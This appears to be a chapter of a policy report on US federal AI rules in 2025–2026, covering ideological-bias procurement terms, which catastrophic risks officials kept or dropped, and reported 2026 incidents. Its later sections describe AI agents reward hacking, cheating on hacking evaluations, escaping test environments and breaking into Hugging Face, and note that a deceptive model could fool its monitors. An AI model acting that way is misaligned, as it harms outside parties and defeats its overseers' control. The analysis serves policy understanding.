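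The administration uses "ideological bias" to mean political slant that it says developers build into their models. The category doesn't fit well under either "safety" or "security", because a slanted answer about tax policy injures nobody and requires no adversary. Trump used the phrase in his January 2025 order, and by March it was reportedly in NIST's agreement with its research consortium. The July order tied ideological bias to federal contracts.

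### Executive Order 14319

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI". Trump's broad definition of DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's outputs, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

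Trump gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third said that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The Viking pictures are plainly inaccurate, and the refusal is unequal treatment. The apocalypse answer is harder to call a factual error, because it is a bad moral judgment about an absurd situation. Two of the three examples concern images, but the order sets requirements for large language models, which it defines as models that produce text.

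Agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admits uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

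The neutrality principle makes an exception for judgments that users can find out about. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for agencies, to let vendors meet this part of the principle through disclosure, for instance by showing the agency the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types a question). A developer could therefore argue that it complies by disclosing a slant, although the same principle demands neutrality.

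The order covers only the models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should be wary of regulating how privately sold models work, but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

### What vendors must disclose

OMB had 120 days to write guidance and took 141, issuing *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December. The memo repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

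At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the product
- tutorials or similar help for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. One such test gives the model paired prompts, such as requests for essays for and against stricter gun laws, and checks whether it argues both sides equally well. Agencies can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights.

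The memo contains some sensible limits. OMB notes that truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there. They also don't cover agencies' work on general testing standards, so NIST and the center can develop ways to measure AI without following the memo.

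Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them. Self-evaluation is hard to avoid for questions about training, which only the developer can answer, but an agency can much more easily test a model's answers itself.

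### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, tried to turn the principles into a standard clause. It published a draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in March, a revision in June and a final version at the end of September. Most of the clause covers protecting government data, but the part on ideology changed the most between versions.

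| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on building in ideology | Yes, with DEI as the example | Yes, with a list of methods but no mention of DEI | Removed |
| Government's own tests | Yes, with secret benchmarks | Yes, with benchmarks revealed only if the government acts on a finding of bias | Yes, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
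| Contractor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap in the contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft was stricter than Trump's order in one respect, because it banned intentional ideological judgments with no exception for judgments that users request or can discover. It also asked contractors for documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST was supposed to be rewriting.

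In June, GSA dropped the mention of DEI from its proposed clause but made the duty stricter. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Jenner & Block lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) called these provisions the one area where the new draft was stricter. The draft's list of forbidden methods included the choice of training data, later training and system prompts. A reseller that had never seen the training data would have had to guarantee that nobody had used it to promote an ideology.

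Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to GSA's revised AI clause, and their main complaints included its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then cut most of that language. A contractor now has to make reasonable efforts to design and train a model that prioritizes accuracy, science and objectivity (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). On a $2 million order, the contractor could owe at most $500,000 for removing the model.

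The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of government-wide contracts on 6 November and to start formal rulemaking later, according to a notice by the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded to the cuts with "Hallelujah" and said they showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) also quotes people who were less satisfied, including Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Contractors must still document on request how they test for the principles, even though the clause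 no longer lists them.

The edited text still uses the word "safety". It requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that increases bias in a model's outputs or weakens its "safety guardrails".

### One example under both kinds of bias

The AI RMF's "harmful bias" and the administration's "ideological bias" can lead to opposite judgments of the same model. Suppose the Department of Labor buys a language model to write profiles of invented workers for a careers website and asks for 100 financial analysts. Only 16 of the profiles describe women, although women make up about 44% of real analysts. The Berkeley test of image generators found the same 16% share. The developer didn't intend this skew, which the model learned from its training text.

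Under the AI RMF, the department has found a likely case of harmful bias, because the gap is far too large to be chance and NIST stresses that bias doesn't require intent. Under Executive Order 14319, the model probably passes. The developer didn't intentionally build in a judgment, and the truth-seeking principle covers requests for facts, not requests for profiles of invented people.

Suppose the developer adds a hidden instruction to make half of the people in any group women. The model writes 50 profiles of women, which is much closer to the real share, so most of NIST's concern goes away. But the developer has deliberately changed how often women appear, which Trump's order counts as DEI. If the developer discloses the instruction, it has a defense, even though the profiles are the same.

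The same instruction might also lead a model to include women among the signers of the Declaration of Independence. That output would be unacceptable under both approaches, under NIST's because it is invalid and under Trump's because it is untrue. The model's refusal to celebrate white people would probably also be unacceptable under both, since it treated users' requests differently according to race.

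The case is harder if a developer retrains the model on better data until about 44 of the 100 profiles describe women. This still deliberately changes the representation of the sexes, but it makes the output more accurate. It is unclear from the order whether that counts as manipulation. The order's emphasis on accuracy suggests that such retraining shouldn't count, but a cautious vendor might leave the number at 16.

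### Can anyone measure neutrality?

In 2025 Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured whether Americans see political slant in AI models by showing them answers to 30 political questions from 24 models, without saying which model wrote each answer. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw a left lean in nearly every model, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

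These results support the administration's belief that models lean left. They don't show that developers intended the lean, which is what the order forbids. An answer can also seem slanted but be correct, if one party dislikes the facts. Hall complains in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration hasn't yet offered guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or on how to avoid sliding into government censorship.

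Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposed a definition that researchers can test. They treat an answer as neutral if people on both sides of an issue approve of it about equally, and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Answers that meet the second condition form what economists call the Pareto frontier. If *s₁* and *s₂* are the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest value of:

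|s₁ − s₂|

Suppose a chatbot could give three answers about abortion. A one-sided answer scores 0.80 with one side and 0.40 with the other, a balanced answer scores 0.68 and 0.65, and a refusal scores 0.45 with both. The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the balanced answer. The balanced answer has a gap of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the one-sided answer, so it counts as neutral.

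Stray and colleagues took 200 prompts on 20 disputed issues from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT wrote the other three, which were a balanced answer and one from each side. The researchers then asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each and had them rate one answer per issue.

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average, and approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that took people's own side. Every model's default answers leaned liberal except Grok's, whose lean varied by issue. It was harder to satisfy everyone on emotionally or politically charged questions than on neutral ones.

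Each of the 1,600 answers got only about 19 ratings, so the averages are much more reliable than any single answer's score. A larger limitation is that approval doesn't measure truth. The researchers avoided this problem by asking about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Trump's order covers both kinds of question. If one side rejects a well-established fact, an answer could gain more balanced approval by being vague about it, while becoming less truth-seeking.

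A test in English alone may also miss a lot. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. The language of the prompt explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in where a model's neutral passages fell as the choice of model did. An agency that serves Spanish speakers would therefore need to test in Spanish too, and OMB says that comparisons across languages will sometimes be necessary.

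### Does the order impose a viewpoint of its own?

The administration has a reasonable case. Federal employees will use these models to summarize evidence and answer the public, and a citizen who asks a government chatbot about gun laws shouldn't get one party's answer. The studies suggest this could happen. The order also leaves private buyers free to choose any model.

Critics can reply that the order isn't neutral because it names DEI as a dogma but names no ideology from the right. It also treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of that dogma, although both are subjects of academic research. If a user asks whether employers discriminate by race, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to describe the evidence. But a vendor worried about its contract might train the model to avoid the subject, in which case the government would have introduced its own slant. Quinn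 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that even the milder final clause leaves officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

Defenders of the order can answer that a buyer may set terms. An agency can specify the contents of a training manual it pays for, and the author has no right to insist on other opinions. This argument is strong when the terms affect only the product the agency buys, but weaker when they affect what the seller does elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the work the government was funding.

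Language models fall somewhere between these cases. Developers usually sell the same underlying model to many customers, so training it to satisfy the federal government can change the answers everyone gets. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies responded to the White House's demand by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. The White House had objected to voluntary federal advice on misinformation because it might affect speech. A contract term backed by financial penalties could affect speech more.

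Agencies could avoid much of this problem by writing their own system prompts. Westwood and colleagues found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the left lean people saw, particularly among Republicans. An agency can add such an instruction to its own chatbot without requiring the developer to retrain the model that everyone else uses.

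## Which catastrophic risks were kept, dropped or added?

Biological weapons and cyberattacks remained on the federal government's list of AI dangers after January 2025, and officials added AI from adversary countries. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developers' or users' direction in a way they can't readily correct. Commerce Secretary Lutnick left this risk out of the center's tasks in June 2025. Seven weeks later the White House brought part of it back as a research problem, and in October 2026 three agencies defined loss of control as a type of incident. The danger that AI could speed up its own development has not returned to the main public documents.

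These changes could mean that Trump's officials dropped accidents and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), or that they moved both under headings such as reliability and security. The second reading fits accidents well but misalignment only in part.

### Nine risks in four sets of documents

In the table, "named" means that officials mentioned the risk as something to prevent, test for or manage. "Implied" means that they used language that covers the risk without mentioning it, or treated it only as a subject for research.

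The first column covers Executive Order 14110, Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, and papers from NIST and the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The last column covers Executive Order 14409 and a national security memorandum, both from June 2026, and that year's federal definitions of AI incidents.

| Risk | Biden's order and AISI papers | June 2025 statement | Action Plan | Documents of 2026 |
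|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named, but only biological |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Absent | Named | Implied |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control and deception | Named | Absent | Implied | Named |
| Accidents in critical systems | Named | Absent | Named | Named |
| AI speeding up its own development | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
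| Mass disinformation | Named | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Job loss | Named | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Adversary AI systems | Implied | Named | Named | Named |

Disinformation is hard to classify as kept or dropped because the White House wanted NIST to stop referring to misinformation but still worried about some false content. Lutnick and the Action Plan both mention "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI. In a passage that AGORA reproduces, the White House calls malicious deepfakes a risk "apparent to many Americans" and warns that people could use fake recordings as evidence in court. It asked NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline. These passages cover foreign propaganda and forged evidence, but not a domestic campaign of false stories about an election.

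The Action Plan kept job loss as a concern, but under a more positive heading, "Empower American Workers in the Age of AI". The White House asked the Labor Department to set up a research hub to plan for a range of possible effects on employment, and to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. These measures treat job loss as a side effect of AI's success that can be managed. The 2026 documents contain nothing similar, but they deal with security and incidents, so "absent" is less significant in that cell of the table than in most others.

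Biden's entry for adversary AI is marked "implied" because his officials worried mainly about foreigners using American technology, for instance by training large models in American data centers. Trump's officials added a concern about Americans using foreign models.

### What the June list left out

Biden issued his National Security Memorandum to carry out a section of Executive Order 14110, as AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* shows. He told AISI to test at least two leading models before their release, if the developers agreed, for four abilities:

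- helping with offensive cyber operations
- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carrying out malicious behavior autonomously
- automating the development and deployment of other models with such abilities

AISI could add other risks it identified. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, Lutnick gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks". These examples cover the first two items on Biden's list but not the other two.

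Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as", so the center could still test for the abilities he left out. He may have thought them too speculative to be "demonstrable", although researchers were already testing models for both. The omission also fits the rest of the statement, in which the danger nearly always comes from a hostile person or country. In that framing, a model that misbehaves by itself is a concern only if it comes from an adversary.

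Lutnick's list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, probably because of a division of labor between agencies and not because he considered the risk small. Biden's memorandum had given the testing for those weapons mainly to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Lutnick put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations, and a serious test of nuclear weapons knowledge would quickly involve classified information.

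The White House named both in July, but the center's focus doesn't seem to have widened. In June 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the center's agreements with developers as concentrating on the same three examples as a year earlier.

### Dangers to test for and problems to research

The Action Plan has a section on testing the most capable models for national security risks. The White House wrote that these models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and gave the examples of cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons (the older CBRN list plus explosives) and "novel security vulnerabilities".

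The last phrase is vague. It could mean flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, or new kinds of flaws in AI systems. A broad reading could also include a model that tries to escape its developer's computers. But the next recommendation in that section is about backdoors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' systems, so the drafters most likely meant attacks.

Their reason for testing American models supports the same conclusion. They wrote that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. That is a good reason to test whether models help with weapons, since an adversary could use an equally capable model for the same purpose, but it gives little reason to test whether an American model deceives its American developer.

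A separate section deals with that problem, though in different terms. The White House wrote there that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood". Developers know in general how language models work, but often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The plan called for a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious technology projects, together with the center and the National Science Foundation. The program would cover three fields:

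- Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model, for example whether it internally represents a statement as false while presenting it as true.
- Control: keeping a model within limits, ideally even if it tries to get around them.
- Robustness: making sure that a model keeps working when somebody gives it misleading or hostile inputs.

Researchers who worry about deceptive AI would ask for much the same program, but the White House justified it as a way to make AI more useful. It argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake", and that breakthroughs would let the country use AI to its "fullest potential" there.

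Someone who wants a useful military tool and someone who worries about loss of control would run the same experiments for a while, but they could respond differently to bad results. If researchers find that a model hides its mistakes from its supervisors, the first will try to fix the model or buy another one. The second will also ask whether the developer should release it to the public at all. The plan doesn't tell the center to ask that question, so the table lists loss of control as "implied".

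### DNA synthesis screening

The strictest measure against catastrophic misuse in the White House's Action Plan would limit where laboratories can buy DNA, and doesn't involve testing AI models. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Some companies screen these orders by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy only from companies that screen orders this way.

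Screening works at a later stage than a chatbot's refusal, because a person who gets instructions from a model, American or Chinese, still needs the physical material. The screening company doesn't have to know whether a model helped or which one it was.

Biden had also tied research funding to screening. Trump's officials wanted to go further and replace voluntary attestation, under which institutions or suppliers declare that they comply, with "enforcement mechanisms". They also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Otherwise, a buyer could split an order for a dangerous sequence among several companies, and each might see too little of it to recognize the danger.

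The measure has a large gap, because it wouldn't cover private buyers with no federal funding. AI may also weaken the screening, since protein-design software can sometimes change a toxin's sequence while preserving its function. Still, the administration's stated policy on biological weapons was tougher than Biden's, so the charge that it lost interest in catastrophic risk is wrong in this area.

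### If systems fail

Accidents reappear in the Action Plan's section on incident response. The White House wrote that "prudent planning is required" to keep damage to critical services and infrastructure small "if systems fail". It didn't limit this to failures caused by attackers.

Most of the recommended actions nevertheless come from cybersecurity. NIST and the center would work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would add AI to its instructions for handling attacks and software flaws, and agencies would share information about vulnerabilities. A team with this training would know how to disconnect a hacked system, but it might be less sure how to handle one that works as its developer built it and still gives dangerous advice.

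Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wanted AI in "safety-critical" uses to be able to detect "performance shifts" as well as malicious activity. Performance can shift without an adversary, as when a program that predicts electricity demand becomes less accurate because more people have bought electric cars since its developer trained it.

### The two presidential documents of June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, is the narrowest document in the last column. Its only test concerns hacking ability. The research group IAPS responded that the order "is focused on cybersecurity", though one of its experts also saw foundations for managing other frontier risks. The order's section on crime, in the text on the White House website, requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. That description may fit no one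 if an agent breaks into a computer without being told to.

Three days later Trump signed a directive on AI for the armed forces, the intelligence services and other national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces Biden's memorandum, including the four tests for AISI. It doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does require national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and Trump defined each word:

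- reliable: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions
- robust: it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions
- steerable: people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives
- controllable: people can monitor what it does and take corrective action

The word "safety" does not appear in the published memorandum, but these definitions cover much of what NIST meant by "safe" in 2023. NIST wanted systems to fail safely when people pushed them beyond the limits of their knowledge, which is close to robustness. It also recommended real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down, which is close to controllability. Steerability resembles what AI researchers call alignment.

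The memorandum puts reliability and control under "assurance", an engineering term for showing that a system does what its buyer needs. Trump defined "AI security" separately, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. The memorandum therefore gives little support to the argument that the government moved misalignment under security, though it does support the argument that misalignment moved under reliability.

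The four qualities also don't cover all of the older concern. A perfectly steerable model pursues whatever objectives its operator gives it, including terrible ones. Controllability depends on monitoring, and a model that deceives its monitors may look controllable until someone needs to control it. The requirement applies only to systems that national security agencies use, so it doesn't cover models that companies release to the public.

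Another requirement could make it slower to correct a faulty model. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This would prevent a vendor from switching off a military system during a battle, but it would also remove a safeguard, since the developer could no longer shut down a faulty model itself. If the developer discovered that the model was falsifying reports, it would have to persuade the agency to act.

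Trump also rescinded the guidance associated with Biden's memorandum. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from the steps leading to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum has no such ban, but it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A classified annex was due by the same date and may cover nuclear command or weapons risks that the public text omits.

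Outside criticism has focused on civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the directive only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. This is a serious complaint about surveillance and the use of force, but it leaves open whether the systems will be reliable.

### Incidents without an attacker

The memorandum's definition of incident response includes both "technical malfunctions" and adversarial attacks. NIST had been taking a similar approach in preparing for its workshop of 14 May 2026.

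*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, proposes two categories. "AI under attack" covers cases where an adversary compromises an AI system, for example by stealing the model or poisoning its data. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from using an AI system or from its failure. Raunak works in NIST's information technology laboratory, and Cihon worked at the center.

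Their examples of misuse include a criminal who gets help with a bioweapon. Their examples of malfunction bring back several subjects missing from the June 2025 list:

- hallucinations, which NIST called confabulation in 2024
- reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, such as a coding agent that edits the tests it is supposed to pass
- sycophancy, including chatbots that encourage a user's delusions or self-harm
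- failures in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure

Reward hacking is a simple form of misalignment. A coding agent that edits its tests is pursuing the score instead of the working software its developer wanted. It has no hostile intent, and no adversary has told it to cheat. The center's staff were therefore naming misalignment as a cause of incidents less than a year after Lutnick left it off their list.

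Raunak and Cihon suggested that officials could limit the second category to harms to "national security and public safety". If a language model invents a test result in one patient's summary and the patient dies, the broad definition clearly covers the death, but under the narrower definition officials would first have to decide whether a single death in a hospital is a matter of public safety.

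NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, which covers both categories. For attacks, NIST plans to update its existing guide to cybersecurity incidents, but for developers' readiness it is still "exploring new resources". It also wants to clarify who is responsible for what when one company builds a model, another sells a product based on it and a third uses the product.

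The report presents workshop participants' views and imposes no duties. It is still good evidence that malfunction remained a concern in federal policy, because NIST traces the work directly to the White House's instruction. The workshop's keynote is weaker evidence that social harms did too, because the speaker, Neil Thompson of MIT, was an outside researcher. According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), he planned to discuss discrimination and privacy harm along with fraud, cyberattacks and system failures.

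In October 2026 the government defined loss of control in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the term "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator has set or measures that ensure human oversight.

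"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to do it. If a criminal hijacks an agent, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event isn't primarily a control incident. The same applies to a model with a planted backdoor. The agencies say that the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent on its own breaks into another company's computers. But an agent that makes an unauthorized payment may cause a control incident without any hacking.

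Two security agencies and NIST adopted a category that excludes adversaries by definition. This category would have been called safety in the older vocabulary, although the document is labeled "Joint Cybersecurity Information".

### Were accidents and misalignment dropped or moved?

Suppose a city lets an AI agent run its water treatment plant, and the agent adds far too much chlorine. This could happen in at least three ways:

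1. A hacker feeds the agent false sensor readings.
2. A sensor breaks, and the agent trusts its readings.
3. The developer has trained the agent to avoid alarms, and it switches off the chlorine alarm instead of keeping the chlorine at the right level.

Every federal approach to AI risk since 2023 covers the hacker's attack. Lutnick's first task for the center, improving the security of AI systems, clearly includes protecting against it.

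The broken sensor causes an ordinary accident. None of the June 2025 tasks mentions such a case, but the Action Plan's language about systems that fail does, and Raunak and Cihon would call it a malfunction. It probably isn't a control incident, because the agent never went beyond its task. Officials omitted accidents from one short statement and included them in a much longer plan seven weeks later, so the claim that they moved the risk is mostly right for accidents.

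The disabled alarm is the example of misalignment. It counts as a malfunction under NIST's proposed categories and very likely as a control incident under the October definition, since the alarm is one of the operator's controls. DARPA's research might help predict it. The national security memorandum wouldn't apply, because a city water department isn't a national security agency.

The public documents no longer include an instruction to look for this behavior in advance. Under Executive Order 14110, a model could count as dangerous because it had the ability to evade human control, even if it had never done so. Biden's memorandum then assigned AISI to test for harmful autonomous behavior before release. The 2026 definition is based on something an agent has done. It applies during training as well as after release, and the agencies define near misses separately. Their approach can therefore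 catch some problems early, but it is a poor substitute for testing if the first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

The center may run such tests without announcing them, and outsiders have fewer ways to check than they did. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, although the center released its draft on measuring uplift later that month. A risk's absence from the public documents is therefore better evidence of what officials were willing to name than of what their staff were testing.

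Biden's record on misalignment was also uneven. His executive order named evasion of human control as a risk, but NIST left it out of its 2024 list of twelve risks because the agency considered it too speculative. The federal program of testing for misalignment was not mature when Trump took office.

The strongest candidate for a dropped risk is AI that speeds up its own development. Biden's memorandum included a form of it in AISI's tests, and neither the Action Plan nor the two presidential documents of 2026 replaced that test. The risk fits poorly in a list of weapons and attackers because faster research isn't itself a harm but makes other risks harder to manage. For example, uplift studies are slow and would go out of date even sooner.

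## What happened to the security language when AI agents escaped control in 2026?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its most capable models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents left test environments and reached other organizations' systems. The harm looked like the work of hackers, but no hostile person had ordered it. The incidents were hard to fit into the language of the federal government, which had spent eighteen months describing AI risk mainly in terms of adversaries.

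On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Some of the substance of "safety" has come back since the incidents, mostly as a duty that companies accept voluntarily. Trump also ordered agencies that day to call all AI "super intelligence", which has made it harder to talk about systems that exceed human ability.

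### An attack without an attacker

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models pursued a good result on a test of hacking skill so aggressively that they broke into a real company.

OpenAI, whose models caused the harm, described the event in terms of security, while the head of Hugging Face, the victim, talked about safety. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that no single company working in secret would solve "AI safety", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its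 models* (2026).

Many headlines said the models had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he told Stokel-Walker, and said the agent had basically cheated. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the event an "accidental cyberattack".

OpenAI's language had changed by 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) still referred to a "security incident", but it analyzed the causes under headings such as "Misalignment in training and evaluation" and "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". OpenAI also used "misalignment" for a separate incident on a German wiki forum, which Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Collins's headline uses "hijacking" for what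 the agent did to the forum, whereas in the center's tests of Chinese models the word had meant that an attacker took over an agent.

| Term | Who used it | What it describes well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber or security incident | OpenAI and Altman, July | The damage to Hugging Face | Why the models attacked |
| Rogue | Headlines, July | The lack of a human order to attack | The models were pursuing a goal people had given them |
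| Accidental cyberattack | DeepLearning.AI | The damage and the lack of human intent | Which company should have prevented it |
| Misalignment | OpenAI, August | The gap between what the developer wanted and what the models did | The harm to somebody else |
| Control incident | NIST, NSA and CISA, October | The operator's loss of control | Whether outsiders suffered |

Under NIST's 2023 definitions, Hugging Face had a security failure when something got into its systems without permission, and OpenAI had a safety failure when its models strayed from their intended function.

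The choice of word affects what people do next. After an ordinary hack, investigators try to identify the hacker so that the government can prosecute or sanction them. Here everybody knew the models belonged to OpenAI, an American company that was running a test. Even the instruction to prosecutors in Trump's June 2026 order doesn't obviously apply to anyone at the company.

Other security measures work whatever the intruder's motive. Up-to-date software makes a server harder for both thieves and agents to enter, and a test network with no route to the internet is harder for either to leave. Involving cybersecurity experts therefore made sense, as long as somebody also asked why the models had attacked.

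A test of hacking ability doesn't measure whether a model will hack without being asked. A model that could break into Hugging Face might well score high on the classified test for "covered frontier models", but another model with the same score could behave very differently when nobody has asked it to hack.

Researchers can test behavior too. DeepLearning.AI reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models and found that all of them tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations, at rates between 8% and 14%. About half of the cheating runs by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, involved attacking a system other than the intended target. If that model's cheating rate was somewhere in the reported range, the number of such attacks in 1,000 runs would be between:

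1,000 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 40

1,000 × 0.14 × 0.5 = 70

The institute calls its counts of cheating a lower bound. The figures don't show how many of the systems were outside the test environment, and good barriers would stop many attempts. But the behavior is too common to be a fluke. Loss of control was now a "demonstrable" risk, to use the Commerce Department's word, even in the strictest sense, because the harm had already happened.

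### How federal officials described the danger

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector", meaning a new route for attackers. Trump set a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries" and hardening computer systems against "external threats" (Federal Register, 2026), but the threat at OpenAI came from inside the company.

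The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) came closer to anticipating what happened. It warned in its summary of the order that models could find unknown flaws and carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input", though this wording still suggests that a person wants the attack to happen.

Officials were still using similar language two months after the breach, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, says he highlighted American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and equipping law enforcement to counter "harmful uses". Testing could cover an agent that attacks on its own initiative, but "harmful uses" again implies a human user. Kratsios also argued against new international governance structures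 that could constrain innovation.

The most precise official term was "control incident", which NIST, the NSA and CISA introduced in October for actions that agents take without being instructed to. The Hugging Face breach would count as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. The agencies kept security language for the damage and added a category for the cause, which is better than using "cyber incident" for both. An investigator who uses both labels has to explain both how the intruder got in and why the developer's controls failed.

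### The White House Accord

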